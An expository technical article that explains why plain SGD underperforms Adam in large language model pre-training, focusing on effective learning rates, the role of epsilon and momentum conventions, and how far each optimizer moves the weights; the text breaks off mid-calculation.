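# Why plain SGD trails Adam in large language model pre-training: the gap in effective learning rates

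## SGD, Adam and the gap between them

Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a large language model (LLM). An algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers in many small steps until the model predicts text well. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which grew out of a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, is the simplest optimizer in wide use. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed a more elaborate one, and Adam-style methods are still the most common choice for LLM pre-training, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). SGD does much worse than Adam in the usual pre-training setup, and researchers disagree about why.

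### What pre-training minimizes

A tokenizer cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model forecasts the next token by outputting a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. If it gave the actual next token probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. Perfect forecasts would give a loss of 0, and spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$.

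Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it is easier to picture. A model that always splits its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 20. Every extra 0.69 of loss doubles the perplexity, so a difference in loss can be bigger than it looks. Validation loss is the loss on text that the optimizer never used.

The internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, written together as one long vector $w$. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Nobody computes it over the whole training set at every step. Instead the training program draws a mini-batch of $B$ sequences $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_B$ and averages their gradients:

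$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(w_t;\xi_b)$$

This mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one. The token batch size is the number of tokens used for each estimate, which equals the number of sequences times the sequence length. Comparisons between optimizers usually fix the token budget, the total number of tokens that a run processes, so doubling the batch size makes the gradient less noisy but halves the number of steps. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that SGD can match Adam when the batch is small enough.

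The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step at time $t$. It normally follows a schedule. During warm-up it climbs in a straight line from zero to a peak, and then it falls along half a cosine wave. With $T$ steps in total and $T_w$ of warm-up, the version that ends at zero is

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\frac{t}{T_w}\ \ (t\le T_w),\qquad \eta_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)\ \ (t>T_w).$$

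The peak $\eta$ is the base learning rate, which researchers set and papers report when they compare optimizers.

### The update rules

In its barest form SGD takes a step against the gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Plain SGD multiplies every gradient entry by the same learning rate $\eta_t$, so a parameter with a gradient entry of 0.001 moves a thousand times as far as one with an entry of 0.000001.

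Practitioners almost always add momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t,\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, m_t$$

The first line multiplies the old average by $\beta$ and adds $1-\beta$ times the new gradient. With the usual $\beta=0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten steps, so noise that flips sign from batch to batch partly cancels while a consistent gradient remains. Unless stated otherwise, "plain SGD" from here on means this version, with momentum, one learning rate for all parameters, and no clipping (no cap on the size of gradients or updates).

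Learning rates from different papers aren't always directly comparable, because an older form of momentum leaves out the factor $1-\beta$. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) does include it. Without the factor, the running sum is ten times as large at $\beta=0.9$, so a learning rate of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.5 in the form used here.

Adam keeps the momentum average and adds a second average, of squared gradients. All operations apply to each parameter separately:

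$$
\begin{aligned}
m_t &= (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1} \quad\text{(average gradient)}\\
v_t &= (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1} \quad\text{(average squared gradient)}\\
\hat m_t &= \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}\\
w_{t+1} &= w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is momentum again. The second is the second-moment estimate $v$, a running average that tracks the recent size of each parameter's gradient. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects this. The correction fades within about a hundred steps at the settings common in LLM work ($\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.95$), and many papers omit it from their notation. The last line divides each parameter's momentum by the typical size of its gradient. The constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division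 by zero.

The effect of the division is clearest at the first step. After the correction, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the ratio $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ (ignoring $\epsilon$), and every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the learning rate, however small that gradient is. Later steps are less uniform because gradients change sign and partly cancel in $m$. Kingma and Ba point out that the learning rate still approximately limits how far any parameter moves in a step, and that the step does not depend on the scale of the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, which cancels in the ratio. Shrinking all gradients a thousandfold would therefore shrink SGD's steps by the same factor but leave Adam's unchanged.

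Most LLM training uses AdamW, a variant of Adam that also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay). The difference is minor here.

### The gap in one example

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two optimizers on a transformer of about 130 million parameters that follows the design of Meta's LLaMA models. The training data came from C4, a cleaned crawl of web text, tokenized with a vocabulary of 32,000. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, the first 500 of them warm-up, and each step used 2,048 sequences of 256 tokens (524,288 tokens). That makes 2.6 billion tokens per run, about 20 per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended for a given amount of computation. Both optimizers used momentum of 0.9. The researchers tuned each optimizer's base learning rate separately and kept the one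 with the best validation perplexity.

| | Adam | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Base learning rate | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Validation loss | 3.11 | 5.07 |
| Perplexity | 22.46 | 158.90 |
| Typical probability of the right token (1 ÷ perplexity) | 4.5% | 0.6% |

SGD's loss is 63% higher than Adam's, and its perplexity is seven times as high. The gap is fairly stable across random seeds. In four runs, Adam's final loss was 3.11 every time, while SGD's was 5.05, 5.05, 5.07 and 6.13. The 6.13 run probably means that a learning rate of 0.5 is close to the highest at which SGD is stable in this setup.

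Adam's result also depended little on $\beta_2$ and weight decay. When Glentis and colleagues varied $\beta_2$ between 0.9 and 0.999, Adam's loss stayed between 3.11 and 3.15, and the best weight decay improved it by only about 0.5%. The SGD result is less certain because they kept momentum at 0.9. Srećković and colleagues also tried 0.95 and 0.98, and used 0.98 for SGD in their longer experiments.

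Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap with a fuller recipe. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, they tuned learning rate and momentum jointly, capped the overall gradient norm at 1 for both optimizers, and used a more recent transformer design with 50 million parameters. After a billion tokens, at 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD's final training loss was only about 8% above Adam's. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference shrank the gap. But the 63% gap came from one fairly bare recipe, and an explanation of it may not apply to a setup where SGD is already much closer to Adam.

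### Where each optimizer took hold

Srećković and colleagues recall that until about 2018 researchers expected SGD with momentum to give better accuracy on unseen data, and reserved Adam for speed runs and quick comparisons. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of convolutional networks, used SGD with momentum 0.9 and batches of 256 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and was divided by ten whenever the error stopped improving. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) kept the same optimizer for much larger batches and raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

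Transformers for language, by contrast, were trained with Adam from the beginning. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained it with Adam and a 4,000-step warm-up. OpenAI's first GPT used Adam with a peak learning rate of 0.00025, according to the model card in Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1*. GPT-3 also used Adam, with the same β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 as the 130M example (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

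Recent experiments still show SGD keeping up better on images than on text. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that normalizes the momentum of a whole weight matrix at once. On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images, SGD lagged for the first 80 of 160 epochs (passes through the data), then caught up when the learning rate dropped, and both finished at about 91.5% accuracy. On a 130M-parameter LLaMA model trained on C4 text, SGD was still far behind at the end of training.

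By 2025, SGD was mostly no longer a serious option for LLM pre-training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned and compared eleven optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, and Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained some 2,900 models to rank another large set in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Neither study included SGD. Semenov and colleagues note that SGD and AdamW often perform comparably in computer vision but very differently in LLM training. Evidence about SGD on language therefore comes mostly from papers that set out to explain the gap. Practitioners now choose mainly between AdamW and newer methods such as Muon, which DeepSeek-V4 adopted for pre-training according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

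The gap also seems specific to pre-training, or at least not common to all LLM training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD matches or beats AdamW when fine-tuning an already trained model with reinforcement learning. SGD also saves up to 15.7 GB of memory in this setting, because Adam stores $v$ alongside $m$ for every parameter.

### The argument to be examined

Zhang and colleagues sort the existing explanations of the gap into three families. Some blame the data, above all the very uneven frequencies of words. Some blame the transformer architecture, whose parts differ greatly in how sharply the loss curves. The rest blame the optimization regime, meaning large batches or unusually heavy noise in the gradients. Glentis and colleagues start elsewhere, from how large the steps are, and attribute a large part of the gap to that. Their argument comes down to five premises:

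1. **Adam's effective learning rates are far larger than SGD's.** The effective learning rate is the factor that actually multiplies a parameter's momentum in the update. For SGD it is the learning rate itself. For Adam it is the learning rate divided by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, which is huge when gradients are tiny, even though Adam's base learning rate of 0.003 looks small beside SGD's 0.5.
2. **SGD therefore moves little.** Its updates are much smaller, and its weights end the run much closer to where they started.
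3. **Pre-training needs large movement.** Gradients in this setting are very small compared with the weights they are supposed to change, so a modest multiplier leaves the weights nearly where they were.
4. **SGD cannot simply raise its learning rate.** Above roughly 0.5 in the 130M example, training diverges: the loss shoots up and does not recover.
5. **SGD closes most of the gap once something lets it use a large learning rate.** With two kinds of clipping that suppress the gradients responsible for the divergence, a learning rate of 100 becomes usable and the loss in the 130M example falls from 5.07 to 3.24.

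The first two premises, that SGD takes small steps and travels a short distance, cannot establish that step size is the problem, however accurate the measurements. Both could be a symptom of bad training as easily as its cause, since an optimizer stuck for some other reason would not travel far either. The fifth premise provides most of the causal evidence because it rests on an intervention: the researchers changed the learning rate and the loss changed with it. But they had to add clipping to do this, and clipping also alters the update. The argument therefore depends on how much of the recovery comes from the larger steps and how much from the clipping that makes them possible.

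## What an effective learning rate is, and how large the gap is

In the 130M example, the best base learning rate is 0.5 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam, yet Adam takes larger steps because it also divides by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$. The effective learning rate includes this division.

### Definition and derivation

Glentis and colleagues define the term for any optimizer that keeps a momentum average and multiplies each entry of it by some non-negative factor. For parameter $i$ at step $t$,

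$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - a_{t,i}\, m_{t,i},\qquad m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

and the effective learning rate is the factor $a_{t,i}$. It gives the change in a weight per unit of momentum.

SGD's rule already has this form, with $a_{t,i}=\eta_t$ for every parameter. Adam's rule needs one regrouping:

$$\eta_t\,\frac{m_{t,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}+\epsilon} = \underbrace{\frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}+\epsilon}}_{a_{t,i}}\; m_{t,i}$$

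This leaves out Adam's short-lived bias correction.

A researcher sets SGD's effective rate directly, whereas Adam's depends on the gradients. With $\beta_2=0.95$, it depends mostly on gradients from the last twenty steps or so, so it can change quickly. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been steady at $s$, and then one batch produces a gradient of $100s$. Adam's $v$ rises about 500-fold and $\sqrt{v}$ about 22-fold, so the effective rate drops to 1/22 of its previous value. The momentum rises about 11-fold, so Adam's step is roughly half its usual size. SGD's rate stays the same, so its step is 11 times as large as usual. An Adam run whose effective rates average 300 is therefore not equivalent to an SGD run with a rate of 300.

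### The measured gap

Glentis and colleagues calculated Adam's effective rates in the 130M run at step 500, the end of warm-up, when the learning rate peaks. They also tracked each layer's average over the whole run. These averages were between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training, while SGD's rate never exceeded 0.5. Glentis and colleagues put the gap at two to four orders of magnitude. Hong, a co-author of the study, showed the step-500 rates as a histogram next to the two base rates in the talk *When Classical Optimization Meets Modern Foundation Models* (2026). SGD's base rate is about 166 times Adam's, but almost all of Adam's effective rates are higher than SGD's once the division by $\sqrt{v}$ is included.

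The measurement also shows how small the gradients are. At the peak base rate of 0.003, an effective rate of 100 means that $\sqrt{v}$ is about $3\times10^{-5}$, and an effective rate of 10,000 means it is about $3\times10^{-7}$. Even the smaller value is 30 times the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, so $\epsilon$ hardly matters for a typical parameter in this run.

These numbers have two limitations. First, a layer average can be much higher than the rate of a typical parameter, because parameters with tiny gradients have huge rates. If nine parameters have a rate of 100 and one has a rate of 10,000, the average is 1,090. The histogram is better evidence because it counts parameters. Second, the gradients come from Adam's own run. SGD reaches different weights with a much higher loss, where gradients may differ in size.

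Still, Adam's range of effective learning rates seems to be a useful guide to what SGD needs. With clipping, SGD closes most of its gap to Adam at a learning rate of 100, which is at the lower end of that range.

*Do We Need Adam?* applies the same formula to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. AdamW's base rate was $10^{-6}$, and its effective rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100. SGD matched AdamW with a rate of 0.1, at the bottom of that range. A lower effective rate doesn't always give worse results, because its effect depends on how far the weights have to move. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so the weights don't have to move as far.

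### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The gradient norm of 0.1 is a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is in line with the values of $\sqrt{v}$ above.

Take a model with 130 million parameters and a gradient of norm 0.1. If all entries had the same size, each would be

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{130{,}000{,}000}} \approx \frac{0.1}{11{,}400} \approx 8.8\times10^{-6}$$

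If the gradients stay at this size for a while, $\sqrt{v}$ settles at the same value. Adam's effective rate at a base rate of 0.003 is then

$$\frac{0.003}{8.8\times10^{-6}+10^{-8}} \approx 340$$

At the same base rate of 0.003, SGD's effective rate is also 0.003, about 114,000 times smaller than Adam's. Raising SGD's rate to its tuned value of 0.5 reduces the gap to a factor of about 680, but divergence limits how far the rate can be raised.

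The gap also depends on model size. If the gradient norm stayed at 0.1 in a model with 7 billion parameters, the typical gradient entry would be about $1.2\times10^{-6}$. Glentis and colleagues found that the best base rates at that size were 0.001 for Adam and 0.25 for SGD. Adam's effective rate would then be about 840, or 3,300 times SGD's. The norm would probably change with model size and batch size, so this calculation only shows the direction of the effect.

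### Why the gap differs between parameters

Real gradients vary widely in size across parameters, and Adam's effective rate is highest where they are smallest. SGD uses the same rate for every parameter, so the gap in effective rate varies by parameter.

The output layer is the clearest case. It has one weight vector for each entry in the vocabulary, or token class. At each position in the text, the model multiplies these vectors by a hidden vector $h$ and turns the results into probabilities. If it gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$, the gradient for that token's weight vector is

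$$(p_j - 1)\,h \ \text{ if } j \text{ is the actual next token},\qquad p_j\,h \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

For a rare token, $p_j$ is almost always close to zero, so its weight vector gets a sizeable gradient only at the few positions where the token occurs. Averaging over half a million positions makes the average gradient tiny. Glentis and colleagues prove, under assumptions meant for early training, that the ratio between two tokens' expected squared gradient norms is at least of the same order as the ratio between their frequencies. A token that occurs 10,000 times as often as another should therefore have a gradient at least about 100 times as large, and an effective rate under Adam about 100 times lower. Hong reports that gradient norms in the output layer span three to four orders of magnitude across token classes, so Adam's effective rates within this matrix should vary about as widely.

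Adam's effective learning rates differ from SGD's in their overall level and in their spread across parameters. If every parameter had the same $\sqrt{v}$, say $s$, Adam would be identical to SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/s$, so raising SGD's learning rate to that value would close the gap. But no single learning rate can reproduce differences between parameters.

*Do We Need Adam?* uses this point to explain why SGD works in reinforcement learning. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was $5.11\times10^{-6}$ in supervised fine-tuning and $2.29\times10^{-7}$ in reinforcement learning, about 22 times smaller. The paper concludes that Adam's per-parameter rates matter less in reinforcement learning. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the values of $\sqrt{v}$ were also lower overall in reinforcement learning. If every $\sqrt{v}$ shrank 22-fold,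 the standard deviation would shrink 22-fold too, but the ratios between different parameters' effective rates would stay the same.

### Multiplying the loss by a constant

The same issue affects the learning rates themselves. Suppose a programmer multiplies the loss by 1,000. This has no effect on which model is best, but it makes every gradient 1,000 times as large. Adam's steps stay the same (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$) because its effective rate falls 1,000-fold. To get SGD's original run back, the programmer has to divide its learning rate by 1,000. In the worked example:

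| | Original loss | Loss × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gradient entry | 0.0000088 | 0.0088 |
| Adam's base rate | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Adam's effective rate | 340 | 0.34 |
| SGD's best rate | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Adam's effective rate ÷ SGD's at the same base rate | 114,000 | 114 |
| Adam's effective rate ÷ SGD's best rate | 680 | 680 |

The factor of 680 in the last row is the only comparison of the optimizers that the rescaling doesn't change, because both of its terms scale in the same way. An effective rate of 340 can't be called large or small without knowing the size of the gradients, and the factor of 114,000 mostly reflects the units of the loss. The ratio of base rates also depends on those units, since SGD's base rate is 166 times Adam's before the rescaling and six times smaller than Adam's after it.

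Such rescalings come up in practice. Measuring the loss in bits instead of natural-log units multiplies it by 1.44, which would lower SGD's best rate from 0.5 to about 0.35. Summing the loss over the 524,288 tokens in a batch instead of averaging it would lower the best rate to about 0.000001.

*Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (2022) tests this for Adam by multiplying the loss by a constant and repeating a grid of training runs. AdamW's results were almost unchanged across the grid, and the best learning rate and weight decay stayed the same. The older practice of adding a penalty on large weights to Adam's gradient did much worse on this test, and its best settings changed completely. These runs used $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which is too small to affect the result much.

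The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator isn't always small enough to ignore. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which trains networks to break a language model's internal activity into simpler features, reports that averaging over the batch can make gradients so small that Adam's steps start to depend on the scale of the loss. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $6.25\times10^{-10}$ fixed the problem in many of the runs. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes a similar case in a transformer with 4.8 billion parameters. The typical gradient entry fell to about $10^{-8}$, the default $\epsilon$, and the updates shrank. When $\sqrt{v}$ equals $\epsilon$, adding $\epsilon$ doubles the denominator and halves the effective rate. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss.

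### A large epsilon turns Adam into SGD

Increasing $\epsilon$ has the opposite effect. Once $\epsilon$ is much larger than every $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is practically the same for all parameters:

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}$$

When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, Adam is effectively SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. In the 130M example, $\epsilon=0.006$ would give $0.003/0.006=0.5$, which is SGD's tuned rate. The typical $\sqrt{v}$ of $8.8\times10^{-6}$ would add only about 0.15% to the denominator. SGD with momentum is thus a special case of Adam, and changing $\epsilon$ moves continuously between the two.

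Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, prove the limit and conclude that Adam should never do worse than momentum SGD if researchers tune all of its settings, including $\epsilon$. Their experiments agreed with this, and the best $\epsilon$ for Adam and two related optimizers spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Earlier studies had found SGD ahead of Adam on some image tasks, but they had left $\epsilon$ at its default.

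The search ranges used by Choi and colleagues also give independent evidence of the gap. They tuned $\eta/\epsilon$, the highest effective rate Adam can reach for any parameter. For a transformer trained on a language dataset of about a billion words, they searched values of $\eta/\epsilon$ from 10 to 1,000. The matching range for momentum SGD, converted to the form of momentum used here at $\beta=0.9$, was 0.001 to 0.1. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, the quoted range was 0.1 to 10 for both optimizers, and $\epsilon$ was at least a million, so Adam was effectively momentum SGD. They picked these ranges after preliminary runs and checked that the best settings were not at the edges. The ranges only give ceilings for Adam, so the real gap was smaller than they suggest, but they pointed to a difference between language and images well before the recent work on SGD.

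*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tests the values in between on small language models that mix attention with state-space layers, an alternative way of processing sequences. Changing $\epsilon$ between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$ moved the loss by less than 0.07. At $10^{-4}$ the loss rose by 0.10 in the narrower of two models and by 0.30 in the wider one. The paper attributes the increase to AdamW starting to behave like SGD when $\epsilon$ is comparable to $\sqrt{v}$. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) derives the same limit theoretically.

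Rare tokens have the smallest gradients in the output layer, so a moderate $\epsilon$ lowers their effective rates long before those of other tokens. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) describes how to isolate this effect for one rare token's weight vector in a six-layer transformer. Since $\epsilon$ appears in neither $m$ nor $v$, the training program can compute during the real run how far the same gradients would have moved the vector with a different $\epsilon$. The calculation holds the gradients fixed, whereas in a separate training run with that $\epsilon$, the weights would follow a different path and produce different gradients.

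### Two ways to write momentum

The older form of momentum, without the factor $1-\beta$, accumulates a running sum:

$$u_t = \beta\, u_{t-1} + g_t,\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta'\, u_t$$

If both start at zero, $u_t = m_t/(1-\beta)$ at every step, so the update equals $\frac{\eta'}{1-\beta}\,m_t$. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta'/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 times $\eta'$ at $\beta=0.9$ and 50 times at $\beta=0.98$. Both Choi and colleagues and *Do We Need Adam?* list SGD without the factor $1-\beta$ and Adam with it in the same table. Comparing SGD's rate from such a table with Adam's effective rate overstates the gap, which in the worked example would look like 6,800 instead of 680.

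Whether the gradient is multiplied by one minus the momentum coefficient matters most when comparing SGD results across papers. Srećković and colleagues ran SGD with momentum 0.98 and learning rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Those are the effective rates if their update includes this factor; otherwise the effective rates are 12.5, 25 and 50. The highest is therefore either 2 or 100 times the limit of 0.5 that Glentis and colleagues found for plain SGD. Even a value of 50 would not contradict that limit, because Srećković and colleagues also clipped gradients and mostly used smaller batches.

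Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD*, use "effective learning rate" for this quantity, $\eta'/(1-\beta)$, with an additional correction when batch sizes differ. They trained an image classifier with momentum of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Runs with equal effective rates reached almost the same training loss when the rate was small, but above a threshold the runs with more momentum did better. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) reports similar agreement for LSTMs, an older type of language model, particularly after the early phase of training. For SGD at a fixed batch size, this usage matches the definition here. The formula doesn't carry over to Adam, because Adam's momentum already includes the factor $1-\beta_1$ and the formula leaves out $\sqrt{v}$.

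### Other meanings of the term

Work on normalization layers uses "effective learning rate" in a different sense. These layers rescale the signals passing through a network, which can make the weights feeding into them scale-invariant, meaning that doubling them all leaves the network's output unchanged. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng et al., 2024) defines the effective rate of such weights as $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for ordinary gradient steps, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the norm of the weights. The gradient of a scale-invariant function shrinks as the weights grow, which accounts for one factor of $\lVert w\rVert$. The second arises because only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. If the optimizer scales the gradient to a fixed length, only the second effect remains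 and the rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$.

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that multiplying the starting weights by $C$ has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by $C^2$. Weights that start ten times as large therefore learn as if SGD's learning rate were 100 times smaller. The effective rate that Glentis and colleagues use does not depend on the size of the weights, so two layers can have the same effective rate and still change by very different proportions.

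Kingma and Ba use the similar phrase "effective step" for the distance a parameter moves, $\eta\,\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$. The learning rate roughly caps this distance, even when the effective learning rate is 340. In the worked example, that rate multiplies a momentum entry of at most about $8.8\times10^{-6}$, and $340\times 8.8\times10^{-6}\approx 0.003$, which is Adam's base rate. When a parameter's gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero, its first step is $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate. That is about 0.45 times at $\beta_2=0.95$, but 3.2 times at $\beta_2=0.999$, which exceeds the usual cap. SGD has no comparable limit, because its step grows in proportion to the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.5 and the same momentum entry, its step would be about $4.4\times10^{-6}$.

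## How far each optimizer moves

How far the weights travel over a run depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size, because steps in opposite directions cancel out.

### Step, path and distance

The update norm is the length of the change that one step makes to the weights. Adding up the update norms of all $T$ steps gives the path length. The distance from initialization is the length of the straight line between the starting weights $w_0$ and the final weights $w_T$. It can never exceed the path length:

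$$\underbrace{\lVert w_T-w_0\rVert}_{\text{distance}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert}_{\text{path length}}$$

Suppose a run takes 5,000 steps, as the 130M example does, and every step $\delta_t$ has the same length $s$. If all the steps point the same way, the distance is $5{,}000\,s$. In general, the squared distance is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t \delta_t\Big\rVert^2=\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2+2\sum_{r<t}\delta_r\cdot\delta_t$$

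In a random walk, each step's direction is independent of the others. The products $\delta_r\cdot\delta_t$ are positive about as often as negative, so they roughly cancel and leave a squared distance of about $5{,}000\,s^2$. The distance is $\sqrt{5{,}000}\,s\approx 71\,s$, about 1/71 of the distance covered by a straight path of the same length. If steps tend to reverse earlier ones, the products are negative on average and the distance falls below $71\,s$.

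Momentum narrows this range. At $\beta=0.9$, each momentum average keeps most of the previous one, so consecutive steps point in similar directions even when the gradients are pure noise. For independent gradients, this lengthens the random walk by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)}=\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$, to about $310\,s$, which makes the straight path only 16 times as long.

### The measured distances

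Glentis and colleagues recorded each layer's update norm throughout the 130M runs, and SGD's was over 100 times smaller than Adam's. They also measured how far the weights ended up from initialization, including for SGD-LL, their name for momentum SGD with a large learning rate and two kinds of clipping to keep it stable.

| | Adam | Plain SGD | SGD-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **130M model** | | | |
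| Distance from initialization | 1,300 | 34 | 390 |
| Typical change per weight | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Validation loss | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
| **350M model** | | | |
| Distance from initialization | 2,700 | 62 | 950 |
| Typical change per weight | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Validation loss | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 |

Adam moved 38 times as far as plain SGD in the smaller model and 44 times as far in the larger one. Glentis and colleagues describe the difference as about 50-fold, slightly more than these ratios of the final distances.

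The distances in the table come from the December 2026 revision of the study. In his May 2026 talk, Hong gave distances for the 130M model that were ten times larger for all three optimizers, and his distances for the 350M model differed from the revised ones by a factor of 80 to 250. The revised numbers are more plausible, because the axis on Hong's plot of distance during the 130M run is labelled only up to 1,000, which fits a final value of 1,300 much better than 13,000.

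Glentis and colleagues also give distances for a model with a billion parameters: 72,000 for Adam, 620 for SGD and 13,000 for SGD-LL. These aren't comparable with the other distances, because they add up how far each weight tensor moved instead of measuring one distance for the whole model. If 200 tensors each moved a distance of 1, the sum would be 200, but the usual calculation would give $\sqrt{200}\approx14$.

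In the 130M results, Adam's steps appear to cancel each other more than SGD's do. If Adam's update norm was at least 100 times SGD's throughout the run, its path was at least 100 times as long, but it ended only 38 times as far from its starting point. Adam's ratio of distance to path length was therefore at most about 40% of SGD's. This estimate is rough because the update norms are averages within layers, while the distances cover the whole model.

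Raising SGD's learning rate 200-fold, from 0.5 to 100, increased the distance it moved only 11-fold. With the same gradients, the distance would have grown 200-fold, whether the path was straight or a random walk. The gradients in the SGD-LL run must therefore have been smaller, cancelled each other more, or been shortened by clipping. The distances alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

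### Distance per weight

A total distance is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of weights. Dividing it by the square root of that number gives the root mean square change per weight. For 130 million weights, the divisor is about 11,400, so a distance of 1,300 becomes 0.11.

*GaLore* (2024), a paper on training with less memory, lists the usual 130M LLaMA model as 12 layers with a hidden size of 768 and an intermediate size of 2,048. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that comes to about 134 million weights. Using this count instead of 130 million changes the result by less than 2%.

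The natural yardstick is the size of the random values with which training begins. In the LLaMA configuration from Hugging Face, the default standard deviation of the initial weights is 0.02. Assuming that the 130M runs used this default, the initial weights had a norm of about 230, and the three optimizers moved by the following amounts relative to it:

- Plain SGD moved by 15% of the initial norm, which can turn the weight vector by at most 9 degrees.
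- SGD-LL moved by 1.7 times the initial norm.
- Adam moved by 5.7 times the initial norm.

At the end of the SGD run, the weights were still mostly the random numbers with which it started.

Plain SGD moved less than 3% as far as Adam but achieved 73% of Adam's loss reduction, lowering the loss from 10.4, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.07. SGD-LL achieved 98% of Adam's reduction with 30% of Adam's distance. These are three separate runs, not three points along one path, but they suggest that extra distance brings sharply diminishing returns.

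The root mean square also doesn't show how the movement is spread across the weights, and a small group that moves a long way can dominate it. The input embedding and the output layer together hold about 37% of the weights in this model, and their vectors for rare and frequent tokens receive very different gradients. Under SGD, some weights may therefore move much farther than the average of 0.003 while others barely move.

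### How much of the movement is noise

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compared the movement of the weights in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, with a random walk. An Adam-style optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so $D$ independent steps should move it about $\eta\sqrt{D}$. In the one layer measured, the weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times that far over 1,000 steps. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio fell from 0.65 early in training to 0.30 late. Successive steps partly cancelled, and they cancelled more as training went on.

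The same yardstick fits the 130M Adam run, with an adjustment for its changing learning rate. The random-walk distance becomes $\sqrt{\sum_t\eta_t^2}$. Warm-up contributes $500\,\eta^2/3$ to the sum, and the cosine decay contributes $4{,}500\times3\eta^2/8$, so at a base rate of 0.003

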